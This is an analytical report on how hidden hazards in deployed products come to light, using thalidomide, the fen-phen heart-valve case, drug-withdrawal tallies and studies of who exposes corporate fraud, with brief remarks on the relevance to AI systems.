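# Which channels uncover hidden hazards in deployed technologies, and what that implies for AI

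## What it means to discover a hazard after release

Here, a hazard is a property of a product that can cause serious harm, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. A post-release hazard is one that comes to light only once the product is in wide use. Drugs, cars, pesticides, medical devices and software have all had such hazards despite testing before sale. A channel is a route by which knowledge of a hazard gets beyond the group that first sees it, such as a doctor's letter to a journal, a regulator's database, a lawsuit or a leaked memo. Channels differ a good deal in speed and in what they can detect, and somebody has to fund or protect them, so it matters which ones have tended to reveal hazards first. Companies and governments now face that question for AI systems. Medicine has a long and well-documented record of discovering hazards after release, and most of the vocabulary comes from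 there.

### Why testing before release misses hazards

Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, described marketing a new drug as a large experiment on a population. In their account, trials before sale show a lot about whether a drug works but relatively little about whether it is safe.

If a harm does not occur among n users, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The rule assumes that the harm strikes each user independently with probability p, so the chance that all n users escape it is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical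 literature in 1975, and its origin is unknown.

If no cases of a harm occur in a trial of 3,000 patients, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients would have about a 74% chance (0.9999^3,000) of not appearing in the trial at all. If half a million people then took the drug, about 50 of them would be harmed. A trial would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

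One case may not be enough to reveal a hazard, because most harms have other causes too. By the middle of 1982, some 500,000 people in Britain had taken the arthritis drug benoxaprofen. Teeling Smith (1982), in *Adverse Reactions and the Community*, a talk from a research office founded by the British drug industry, estimated the drug's death rate at around 1 in 10,000. A monitoring unit in Southampton had included the drug in a scheme that asked 9,000 doctors about 16,000 patients. It found three cases of possible liver damage, too few to justify a warning when ordinary illness would have produced about two. Teeling Smith also cited the epidemiologists Shapiro and Sloane, who estimated how much follow-up it takes to detect an added risk of a disease that already strikes 1 in 100,000 people a year. Detecting an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 takes about 100,000 patient-years, and detecting an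 extra risk of 1 in 50,000 takes more than 1.5 million.

The rule of three applies only when no events are observed. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that zero liver events among 1,250 patients would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 such events were expected anyway, so the study included a comparison group. Regulators also ask companies to use the rule to estimate the frequency of a reaction discovered only after a drug goes on sale. Counts of reports can't provide that frequency because doctors and patients report only a fraction of the reactions they see.

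Enrolling more patients in a trial would not reveal harms that take years to appear. Practolol, a heart drug, went on sale in Britain in 1970. It slowly caused an unusual rash, then eye damage, then obstruction of the gut. Teeling Smith dated the first reports to 1974. When the company withdrew the oral forms in September 1976, patients had taken the drug for about a million patient-years and there were over 1,000 cases of damage. Diethylstilboestrol, a hormone that doctors prescribed in pregnancy, took even longer to show harm, longer than any company would run a trial. Jan Vandenbroucke recounts in the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* that a young woman developed a rare vaginal tumour two decades after her mother had taken the drug, and that the mother suggested it as the cause.

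Trial participants also tend to be healthier and younger than the people who later use the product. The deaths specific to benoxaprofen came from liver damage in the elderly, and Teeling Smith cited this as a reason to study new medicines more carefully in old people.

Hazards can also come from uses that nobody tested. In September 1960, William McBride, a Sydney obstetrician, agreed to try Distaval, a sleeping pill containing thalidomide, as a sedative in labour. When the usual treatment failed to help a pregnant patient with severe vomiting, he gave her two tablets. The vomiting stopped, and he made the drug his regular remedy for morning sickness, according to an excerpt from Jennifer Vanderbes's book *Wonder Drug* in EDSITEment's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*. Nobody had given thalidomide to a pregnant animal before people took it, according to *The History of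 Thalidomide*, a chapter that defends animal testing. Yet Grünenthal, the West German company behind the drug, seems to have foreseen its use in pregnancy. Michael Magazanik, a lawyer for Australian victims, told Freckelton in *Nazis, lies and spying private detectives* that the company was assuring doctors at the time that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

### First alert, verification and corrective action

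Asking who discovered a hazard usually means asking several questions, so this report separates discovery into three stages, which are enough for comparing channels. The first alert is the earliest report that links the product to the harm and reaches someone able to follow it up. Verification is the later work that shows beyond reasonable doubt that the product causes the harm. Corrective action is a warning, repair, recall, withdrawal or change to the product. Drug-safety specialists divide the process more finely. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) lists the detection, validation, prioritisation and assessment of signals. A signal is information that suggests a new causal link strongly enough to justify checking.

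Thalidomide is a good test of the scheme because so many people can claim to have discovered its hazard. Grünenthal began selling the drug in West Germany in 1957 as Contergan, and the Distillers Company sold it in Britain and the Commonwealth. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. The typical malformation was phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing.

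German doctors noticed the outbreak well before they identified its cause. Two of them, Kosenow and Pfeiffer, presented two cases at a paediatric meeting in September 1960. A year later the paediatrician Wiedemann reported 13 cases of limb deformity in ten months at a clinic that had seen four in the whole of the 1950s, and blamed an unidentified new toxic factor. Another paediatrician, Weicker, came closest to finding the cause. In August 1961 Weicker had detailed histories of 20 affected children, five of which mentioned Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, Weicker dropped the lead in the mistaken belief that Americans took the drug widely and had no such births. None of this counts as a first alert, because nobody had yet told anyone that the drug was to blame.

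McBride linked Distaval to birth malformations in June 1961. He had delivered three babies with similar malformations on 4 May, 24 May and 8 June, at a hospital with 4,000 births a year where he had not seen a case of phocomelia before. He did not suspect the drug after the first birth, and five days later he wrote to Distillers to praise it. According to the EDSITEment excerpt, the ward nurses first noticed that the miscarriages and odd malformations were all among his patients, and the night supervisor, Sister Patricia Sparrow, told him. After the third birth he went through the patients' records and found Distaval in each. He telephoned the company's Sydney office, where the sales manager thought the idea preposterous. The hospital's superintendent, John Newlinds, took it seriously and had the drug removed from the pharmacy by 13 June.

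The June date is fairly safe. Magazanik, whose book came out of the later Australian litigation, dates warnings to the company to June and July 1961, as reported in BioSpace's *New Book Claims Grunenthal GmbH Knew About Thalidomide Risk*. The hospital's own withdrawal of the drug also supports June. However, Widukind Lenz, the Hamburg paediatrician who made the link in Germany, said in a 1992 lecture printed in Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz* that there were only conflicting and undocumented reports of how McBride's colleagues and the Australian office had reacted. Distillers in Britain received the news on 21 November. McBride's published letter is a poor guide to who was first, because it appeared in *The Lancet* on 16 December, about two weeks after the drug had left the British market.

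Lenz came to the idea separately on 11 November, partly through a clue from patients' families. According to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, a father suspected Contergan because he had read that the tablets could damage nerves. Publicity about one hazard of the drug thus helped expose another. Lenz warned Grünenthal by telephone and followed up with a registered letter on 16 November. Two days later he told a conference in Düsseldorf that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy (figure from Sydney University Press).

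Lenz also did most of the verification. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that 0.17% of all newborns in Hamburg had the new malformation, while other malformations had not become more common, which counts against a general rise or better record-keeping as the explanation. George Somers, the chief pharmacologist at Distillers, produced similar limb defects in rabbits and published the result on 28 April 1962. That month Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, still had doubts, because some mothers who took the drug had healthy babies and some mothers of affected babies denied taking it. But the drug did no such damage after about the fiftieth day of pregnancy, so mothers who took it later could have healthy babies, and some combination products contained it without naming it, so mothers could have taken it unknowingly. Warkany was convinced when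 the epidemic disappeared after the drug's withdrawal.

Some of the proof came from the corrective action itself, so the stages did not follow their textbook order. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in late November 1961, after ten days of talks with Lenz, outside experts and health authorities. Lenz attributed the withdrawal largely to the press. According to DW, the national newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* had reported the suspicion about the drug on 26 November.

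Regulators deserve less credit for discovering thalidomide's harms than one might expect. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration deserves praise for keeping the drug off the American market, but she did not know about the birth defects. *Was Thalidomide Safe?* in Scientific American dates her letter calling the application incomplete to 10 November 1960, seven weeks before a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, published the first journal report of nerve damage, which added to her doubts. When Britain's health minister was asked what he had done to alert doctors to the nerve damage, he answered that the makers had been telling them since December 1960 (Hansard 1962). New Zealand's health department ordered the destruction of remaining stocks on 27 July 1962, almost eight months after the manufacturers' recall (Klausen). Regulators had few means of doing better. *Opportunities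 Missed, Warnings Ignored* (Anderson 2016) examined three chances that Britain supposedly missed before 1961, including a reporting scheme and a drug regulator, and concluded that taking all three would probably not have averted the whole disaster.

### The coding rule and the channels

The rest of this report credits each discovery to the channel that raised the first alert and mentions later contributions separately. Thalidomide's birth defects therefore count as a discovery by clinicians and users, whether McBride or the nurses deserve the larger share of the credit. Any tally of discoveries, such as Venning's of 18 adverse drug reactions, needs a rule like this. The evidence for first alerts can be thin, however, because they are often phone calls or corridor conversations. The rule can also give full credit to a warning that nobody heeded for months.

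The channels are these:

- Clinicians and users, who notice harm in the course of treatment or ordinary use and describe it in case reports, each covering one person or a few.
- Formal surveillance by regulators and manufacturers. This includes spontaneous reporting systems, the official databases that collect case reports, and active surveillance, a planned search of health records, registries or usage logs. If a doctor's report already blames the product, the alert is the doctor's. Surveillance gets the credit when the link first shows up in the pooled data.
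- Outside researchers, who study a product without working for its maker or its regulator.
- Whistleblowers, who carry knowledge out of an organisation against its wishes.
- Lawyers and journalists, who dig up documents and witnesses. Lawyers have pre-trial disclosure, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents.
- The maker itself, when its staff find a fault and the company tells customers, a regulator or the public.

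A company that finds a fault in its product counts here as having discovered it only if it tells others. If it keeps quiet, the credit goes to whoever first discloses the fault. Makers can be well placed to discover hazards first. Teeling Smith pointed out that a drug company receives reports from every country where it sells, while a government scheme relies mainly on reports from its own country.

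### Three questions that help predict the channel

A rare harm is easier to recognise from a few cases than a common one. Phocomelia was almost recognisable from a single case. A Munich gynaecologist who saw one in 1959 found nothing like it in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913. Even so, McBride needed three cases. Heart attacks, by contrast, are common and have many causes, and Norén and colleagues give them as an example of an event that is particularly hard to attribute to a drug. A doctor whose patient has a heart attack while taking a new painkiller has no reason to blame the painkiller. Detecting such harms requires comparisons across large populations, so surveillance systems and researchers with data are better placed to find them.

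Whether outsiders can discover a hazard depends partly on whether they can obtain and test the product. Anyone with thalidomide tablets and some pregnant rabbits could in principle have done what Somers did. McBride twice asked the professor of pharmacology at the University of Sydney to try animal tests, but the professor did not think the evidence justified the expense. Access doesn't guarantee a right answer, either. Several laboratories later found no effect, and *The History of Thalidomide* suggests that many were using solutions in which the drug had already broken down. Outsiders can send questions to a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers, but they usually cannot inspect the model, and the maker can close their accounts.

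Which channels can uncover a hazard depends on whether the maker already knows about it. If it doesn't, there is nothing to leak or for a court to extract, so someone has to see the harm or test the product. If it does, the evidence is in its files, and the useful channels are those that can expose them, such as leaks and lawsuits. Pharmacists and doctors had been telling representatives of Grünenthal, the maker of thalidomide, about cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April 1959. When a neurologist named Voss raised the possibility of nerve damage that October, the company replied that it had heard of no such side effects. According to the Australian Book Review, lawyers for Australian victims found half a century later that executives in the Distillers office in Sydney had failed to act on reports of birth defects for six months in 1961.

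## How often each channel came first

Thalidomide is only one case. Finding out which channel usually comes first would require tracing each hazard on a list of known hazards back to its first alert, then counting how many of those alerts came from each channel. This is slow, and most researchers who have tried something like it counted what was easier to look up, such as the evidence a regulator had when it acted.

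### Drug reactions

In 1983 Venning traced 18 important drug reactions back to their first alerts. Almost all the alerts were anecdotal, meaning they described harm in one or a few patients and did not come from a planned study. Thalidomide fits this pattern, but the sample is small. Venning also started from reactions already known to be real and important, so the sample contains no false alarms, which Venning had studied separately in 1982.

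The closest thing to a larger count of first alerts covers only deaths. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, found 95 drugs that regulators or makers had withdrawn since 1950 with death as a stated reason, and looked for the first report of a death for each. The first report came from doctors for 72 of the drugs (76%). For 17 drugs (18%) it had gone to a regulator, and for two it came from a clinical trial. The few remaining sources included a government inquiry and a coroner's report.

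Doctors may well have written many of the 17 reports counted under "regulator", because that label describes who received a report, while "doctor" describes who wrote it. So 76% and 18% can't be read as the shares for clinicians and formal surveillance. The first death also isn't always the first alert. If a drug damages the liver, a doctor may report the damage in a patient who recovered, years before anyone reports a death. Some deaths never reach the journals. Of the eight deaths from dithiazanine iodide, a drug against intestinal worms, only two appeared in journals, and the other six were in a company brochure.

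The same three researchers, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, later compiled a much longer list in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016). It covers prescription medicines withdrawn in at least one country, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. The researchers graded the best evidence available before the year of the first withdrawal on a five-level scale, from systematic reviews at the top to reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom. For 330 of the 462 drugs (71%), the best evidence was case reports. For another 43 it was cohort or similar follow-up studies, for 27 it was randomised trials, and for six it was systematic reviews. The remaining 56 had only reasoning about mechanisms.

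The scale puts case reports on the same level as case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't, so 71% is probably a little too high for case reports alone. The difference is unlikely to be large, since the 2015 study counted the two separately and found 79 withdrawals based on case reports and three based on case-control studies.

Case reports were the best evidence for a smaller share of newer withdrawn drugs. The counts were 58 of 68 for drugs launched in the 1950s (85%), 65 of 88 for the 1960s (74%), 54 of 77 for the 1970s (70%), 34 of 50 for the 1980s (68%), 27 of 45 for the 1990s (60%, although the paper prints 64%) and 9 of 26 for 2000 to 2008 (35%). The last group is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 54%, so the size of the latest drop is quite uncertain.

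The share of withdrawals resting on case reports can fall even if doctors raise the first alert as often as before. This would happen if regulators used to act on those alerts but now wait for a trial. Something like this happened with the thiazolidinediones, a class of diabetes drugs that can cause heart failure. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* (Singh and Loke, 2012) describes how case reports of heart failure came first and later trials recorded it in much greater detail, so a count based on the best evidence would credit the trials.

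Case reports can also be the best evidence because nobody looked further. The 2015 study cites a follow-up of 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals had described in case reports in 1997. Nobody had evaluated 52 of them in any detail, and controlled studies supported only three. A withdrawal doesn't prove that the suspicion was right, either. Of the 462 drugs, 179 (39%) were withdrawn in only one country. Some of these may never have been sold anywhere else, but in other cases foreign regulators presumably saw the same reports and were not convinced. So an unknown number of the 330 could have been withdrawn because of false alarms.

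In the same data, the median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was 6 years, and the middle half of the drugs took between 1 and 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was 3 years. Among the 95 drugs linked to deaths, phenobarbital had the longest delay. The first reported death was in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985. Reports have tended to come sooner after launch for newer drugs, but Onakpoya and colleagues found that earlier reports did not lead to quicker withdrawals.

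Some of that delay is an effect of hindsight. The researchers measured it from the earliest report they could find, and a regulator reading that report at the time could not have known it would matter. Still, 38 of 81 drugs launched after 1950 stayed on sale everywhere for more than two years after the first reported death.

A list of withdrawals also leaves out the many hazards that led only to a new warning on the label. *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders* (Sartori, Aronson and Onakpoya, 2020) proposes a much broader survey, covering signals announced by regulators, companies, academics and others. The researchers planned to search four literature databases, the websites of 35 regulators and a number of drug bulletins.

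Norén and colleagues report that of the more than 2,400 signals in that survey, which covered 1986 to 2019, only 2.9%, or about 70, relied on epidemiological data such as health records. Most of those 70 had first appeared elsewhere, for example in a trial or in case reports, and the data were used to check them. So fewer than about 35 signals, under 1.5% of the total, could have started in epidemiological data.

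The review's rules may have lowered the 2.9% figure. Sartori and colleagues planned to include an observational study only if it clearly aimed to detect signals and its authors called the finding a "signal". A study by an academic who found that a drug raised the risk of heart attacks, but called this an "association", would be left out, whereas regulators and drug-safety centres routinely use the word "signal". The plan also did not include checking whether a signal later proved true, and the same drug and reaction could count twice if two organisations announced it. So 2.9% is better evidence about how drug-safety specialists work than about how harms are discovered in general.

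Counts of regulatory action give a similar picture. About two thirds of the major safety actions that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took in 2009 relied on spontaneous reports, according to a review that Singh and Loke cite. Major actions here include withdrawals, contraindications and boxed warnings, the most prominent kind of warning on a US drug label. The 2015 study cites three smaller tallies of withdrawals:

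- Of 11 products withdrawn between 1999 and 2001, spontaneous reports supported the decision for eight.
- Of 19 products withdrawn between 2002 and 2011, case reports featured in 18 decisions and randomised trials in 12.
- For 22 drugs withdrawn in Spain in the 1990s, case reports were the main source.

The middle tally allowed more than one kind of evidence for each drug, which gives a rather different impression from counting only the best kind. Trials and case reports evidently often support the same decision.

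A further problem with all the figures on spontaneous reports is that they don't separate decisions that began with a doctor who already blamed the drug from those that began with an analyst who first saw the pattern in the pooled data.

Even so, the drug studies have different flaws and reach similar conclusions. Stricker (2018), in *Adverse reaction signal detection methodology in pharmacoepidemiology*, judged that spontaneous reporting together with the medical literature had been the most effective way to recognise new reactions since thalidomide. Most first alerts for drugs probably came from reports about individual patients. It is hard to say how large that majority is, or how much of it came from clinicians acting alone.

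### Medical devices

The evidence for devices is thinner. Nearly half of the FDA's safety communications about medical devices began with adverse-event reports in its databases, according to an analysis cited in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023). This figure comes closer than a grading of evidence to counting where concerns started, but it combines reports from clinicians and manufacturers, which are separate channels.

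Recall records usually contain too little information to establish who noticed a problem first. The FDA assigns each recall a root cause, but the only account of events is usually a sentence or so from the manufacturer. Dubin and colleagues followed 373 high-risk devices that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, 193 recalls had affected 97 of them. The FDA attributed 56 of those recalls (29%) to device design, 22 to process control and 21 to software design.

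Sometimes the entry doesn't even make the cause clear. The HeartMate II, a heart pump, was recalled in 2012 because a part kept disconnecting. The database doesn't link the fault to a 2010 change in that part's design.

### Corporate fraud

The drug studies mostly sort discoveries by type of evidence, so whistleblowers, lawyers and journalists could hardly appear in them as sources. If an employee leaked the results of a hidden trial and a regulator then withdrew the drug, the study would list the trial as the source. The broadest count across channels comes from outside product safety.

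Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged US corporate frauds. To select these cases, they started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, dropped those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and applied a few more filters. The frauds are alleged because the companies settled before any verdict.

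For each case, the three researchers searched the news coverage, about 800 articles on average, for "the initial force that starts the landslide", which is close to the idea of a first alert. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the media called the whistleblower. A law student and at least one of the researchers coded every case independently, and the researchers coded them all again a year later.

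The company's management or board revealed 64 of the 216 frauds (30%), mostly after a change of managers or during a financial crisis. Outsiders and employees revealed the other 152. The breakdown below comes from the October 2009 manuscript of the article.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14% |
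| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% |
| Media | 20 | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other government agencies | 20 | 13% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% |

The 2007 working paper has somewhat different shares: 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% each for the media and auditors, and 6% for the SEC. No group dominates in either version. The SEC and the auditors, who have the most obvious duty to catch fraud, together account for less than a fifth of the cases in the later version.

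The sample consists entirely of lawsuits, but law firms were the first to reveal the fraud in only five of the 216 cases. Dyck and colleagues point out that lawsuits may still do a lot to punish fraud and to make other people's accusations credible.

Each channel's share depends a good deal on how the cases are coded and weighted. Short sellers have reasons to stay anonymous, and at first Dyck and colleagues could credit them with only five cases. They then reassigned to short sellers any case in which bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the news broke. That raised the short sellers' count to 22, and ten of the added cases had previously been credited to the companies themselves. The media's share may be too high, because journalists got the credit whenever a story named no source, even though an employee could have secretly tipped them off. When the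 researchers weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share rose from 13% to 24%, which suggests that journalists concentrate on the biggest frauds.

Rewards seem to affect whether employees report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies do much of their business with the government, so their employees have more chances to earn a reward. Employees revealed 7 of 17 healthcare frauds (41%) and 19 of 135 frauds in other industries (14%).

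Dyck and colleagues tested three other possible explanations. Rewards might attract baseless accusations, but frivolous suits were less common in healthcare (13 of 30, by the paper's counts) than elsewhere (272 of 471). Employees in regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, but they found no sign of this. Healthcare firms might have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what executives do. Flatter firms did have more employee whistleblowers, but accounting for management layers left the healthcare effect about the same size.

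I would expect some of the 27-point gap to come from rewards, but its size rests on seven cases.

A confidence interval for 7 out of 17 is about 22% to 64%. The other industries also include defence contractors, whose employees can claim the same rewards, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

Fraud resembles only some product hazards. Managers who falsify accounts know what they are doing, and so do some of their staff. The Distillers office in Sydney was in a similar position by late 1961, but a year earlier nobody there had yet connected thalidomide with birth defects. Fraud also produces no patients, so it has no counterpart to a nurse who notices that one doctor's deliveries are going wrong. The fraud shares are therefore a rough guide to hazards that a maker is hiding, and a poor one to hazards nobody has recognised yet.

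### Effort and undiscovered hazards

A channel's share of discoveries depends partly on how much people use it. Suppose that drug-safety organisations put 95% of their effort into case reports and 5% into searching health records, and that case reports produce 90% of the discoveries and record searches the other 10%. Record searches would then produce about twice as many discoveries per unit of effort, despite their much smaller share. None of the drug studies measured effort, so nobody can do this calculation with their data.

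How widely a method is used matters particularly for the 2.9% figure. Norén and colleagues found surprisingly few published examples of organisations whose routine searches of health data for new signals had prompted regulatory action. A method that few organisations use can't come first very often. But more searching might not help. Organisations may avoid it because it works badly, and one pilot search of British primary-care records found no new adverse reactions.

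Shares also have to add up to 100%, so one channel can lose share because another has improved. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for auditors and gave employees who report fraud more protection against dismissal. Auditors' share of detected frauds then rose from 7 of 114 (6%) to 9 of 38 (24%), while employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues saw no evidence that the job protection had worked. But excluding the frauds that auditors caught, employees revealed 21 of 107 (20%) before the Act and 5 of 29 (17%) after it, which is little change for such small numbers.

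A group with a low share may still have much to tell. Dyck and colleagues argue that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. Yet 82% of the employees who revealed a fraud under their own names said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. Employees might reveal many more frauds if speaking up harmed them less.

The most serious gap in any tally is the hazards nobody has found. People notice distinctive harms like phocomelia, but they may never notice a small rise in heart attacks. Case reports may therefore have a high share partly because the hazards they are good at finding are the ones we know about.

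*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, short sellers and investors began looking at them much more closely. Other companies got less of this extra attention.

Let f be the share of companies committing fraud and d the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times. Among ordinary companies, the share caught is f × d. The estimate then needs two assumptions:

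1. Andersen's clients were as likely to have committed fraud as anyone else, so f is the same for both groups.
2. The extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, so the share caught among them is simply f.

Dividing the share caught among ordinary companies by the share caught among former Andersen clients gives (f × d)/f = d. For instance, if 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients were caught, d would be one third.

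The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Across four measures of misconduct, their estimates of d ranged from 0.29 to 0.52. Their preferred estimate is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two frauds in three normally stay hidden. It combines frauds that auditors detected with corrections to published accounts, because new auditors were most likely to catch these.

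The second assumption is surely too strong, but any frauds the scrutiny missed would make the true d lower and the amount of hidden fraud larger. The first assumption is more worrying, because the method would exaggerate the amount of hidden fraud if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest. The researchers compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the exercise for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. None of the three ratios they could calculate differed significantly from 1, although the one for securities fraud was 0.63 and rested on only 53 cases.

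So the shares in the 2010 study probably describe a minority of frauds, and the mix of people who know about the hidden majority could be quite different. The one-third figure applies to fraud at large US companies, and there is no good reason to assume the same rate for drugs or devices. But the Andersen episode suggests that sudden scrutiny from several directions can uncover a lot that ordinary monitoring misses.

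The studies count such different things that an average of their percentages would be meaningless.

| Study | What it counted | Sample | Result | First alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venning, 1983 | How important drug reactions first came to notice | 18 reactions | Almost always anecdotal reports | Yes |
| Onakpoya and colleagues, 2015 | Source of the first reported death | 95 withdrawn drugs | Doctors 76%, reports to regulators 18% | Nearly, but deaths only |
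| Onakpoya and colleagues, 2016 | Best evidence before withdrawal | 462 withdrawn drugs | Case reports 71% | No |
| Survey planned by Sartori and colleagues | Evidence behind announced signals | Over 2,400 signals | Epidemiological data 2.9% | No |
| Review cited by Singh and Loke | Evidence behind regulatory action | Major FDA drug-safety actions in 2009 | Spontaneous reports about two thirds | No |
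| Analysis cited by Dubin and colleagues | Source of safety communications | FDA communications about devices | Adverse-event reports nearly half | Partly |
| Dyck and colleagues, 2010 | Who first revealed a fraud | 152 frauds not revealed by the company | Employees 17%, media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 11%, SEC 7% | Yes, for fraud |
| Dyck and colleagues, 2023 | Share of frauds that come to light | 2,757 large companies | About one third | No |

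## Case reports from clinicians and users

The case reports that dominate the drug counts begin when someone notices an unusual harm and suspects a product. That person usually looks for similar cases, then tells a journal, the maker or a regulator. In 1997, two American diet drugs were withdrawn eight months after a doctor's phone call, and the doctors involved recorded who had noticed what and when.

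### Fen-phen and heart valves

The FDA had approved the appetite suppressants fenfluramine and phentermine individually for short-term use, but doctors prescribed them together as "fen-phen", often for many months. *Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine* (Connolly, Crary and colleagues, 1997) put US prescriptions for the two drugs at more than 18 million in 1996.

Pam Ruff, who made ultrasound images of hearts in Fargo, North Dakota, collected cases of valve disease that all looked odd in the same way, and told one patient "I think it's those pills", according to the broadcaster Prairie Public (2022). Jack Crary, a doctor at the medical centre where Ruff worked, reviewed the cases. All 12 patients had taken the diet drug combination fen-phen. In January 1997 Crary phoned the Mayo Clinic, a large referral hospital in Minnesota, to ask whether anyone knew of a link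 between diet drugs and valve disease.

Doctors at Mayo had seen a similar case. In May 1996 a surgeon there repaired a 41-year-old woman's heart valve and found it glistening white, like valves damaged by ergotamine, a migraine drug she had never taken. That July another doctor learned that she had used fen-phen for 25 months. A second patient came to Mayo in the same month as Crary's call, and an ultrasound from two years earlier showed that her valves had been normal before she took the drugs. In March a former patient called her surgeon about new heart trouble, and he learned that she had taken them too. In April a Mayo cardiologist working in another city, who had not heard about any of this, asked a colleague much the same question as Crary had.

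By then there were 24 women, 19 from Fargo and five from Mayo. Nobody had searched a database or asked other clinics for cases. The doctors who prescribed the pills did not later examine the women's hearts, so they had little chance of connecting the pills to the valve disease. Sonographers were much better placed to do so, because they look at hearts all day and know what ordinary valve disease looks like.

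The findings became public on 8 July 1997, seven weeks before the journal printed them. That day the FDA (1997) said there was no conclusive evidence of cause and effect, but it issued a warning because the disease was serious and rare in otherwise healthy women of that age. It then wrote to 700,000 practitioners and institutions asking them to report similar cases. By 30 September it had 144 reports, including the original 24, according to CDC's *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997).

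The FDA also obtained five ultrasound surveys of people who had taken fenfluramine or its close relative dexfenfluramine and had no obvious heart symptoms. About 33% of them had leaking valves, compared with an expected 5% or less in the general population. The surveys had no comparison group of obese people who had not taken the drugs, so the exact size of the excess was uncertain. A stethoscope would have missed most cases, because only 17% of those affected had an audible murmur. The manufacturers withdrew both drugs on 15 September, ten weeks after the public warning.

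### What makes a single case convincing

An illness that follows the use of a product may be a coincidence. If n people use a product, and an illness occurs at a rate of b per person per year whether they use it or not, the expected number of coincidental cases within t years of use is n × b × t. With a million users, a one-month window and an illness that affects one person in a million each year, that is about 0.08 cases, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 11,000. But if the illness is a heart attack, with a rate of, say, 2 per 1,000 people a year, about 170 users will have one that month anyway, so three reports don't suggest that the product was the cause.

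Even reports of a rare illness call for some caution, because doctors prescribe many drugs and patients get many diseases. Among 10,000 drug-disease pairs like the one above, about one would produce three cases by chance. Begaud (1994), in *False-positives in spontaneous reporting*, noted that the problem of coincidental reports had received little attention.

Close timing makes t smaller, so coincidence is less likely. If the harm follows within an hour instead of a month, the expected number of coincidences falls by a factor of about 700. The location of the harm can also help rule out coincidence. When skin loses its colour exactly where a doctor has used hydrocortisone, few other explanations are plausible.

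Improvement after a patient stops using a product, called a positive dechallenge, is weaker evidence that the product caused the problem than it looks. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* points out that some conditions come and go by themselves, and that any treatment given at the same time makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement. Patients may also stop several things at once. *Correlation versus Causation*, a study of the painkiller flupirtine, found 32 liver cases that improved after patients stopped the drug, but with no record of what else the patients were taking. They had quite possibly stopped other painkillers too.

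If the harm returns when the patient restarts the product (a positive rechallenge), the evidence against the product is much stronger, because a coincidence would have to happen twice. But restarting a suspected product on purpose is often unethical. Only 15 of the 226 flupirtine liver cases recorded a restart, mostly by patients who took the drug again without medical supervision. The harm returned or got worse in 13 of the 14 cases with a known outcome. In a WHO database of skin reactions to traditional medicines in Asia, 52.1% of reports recorded improvement after stopping and 0.3% recorded a return after restarting, according to *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines*.

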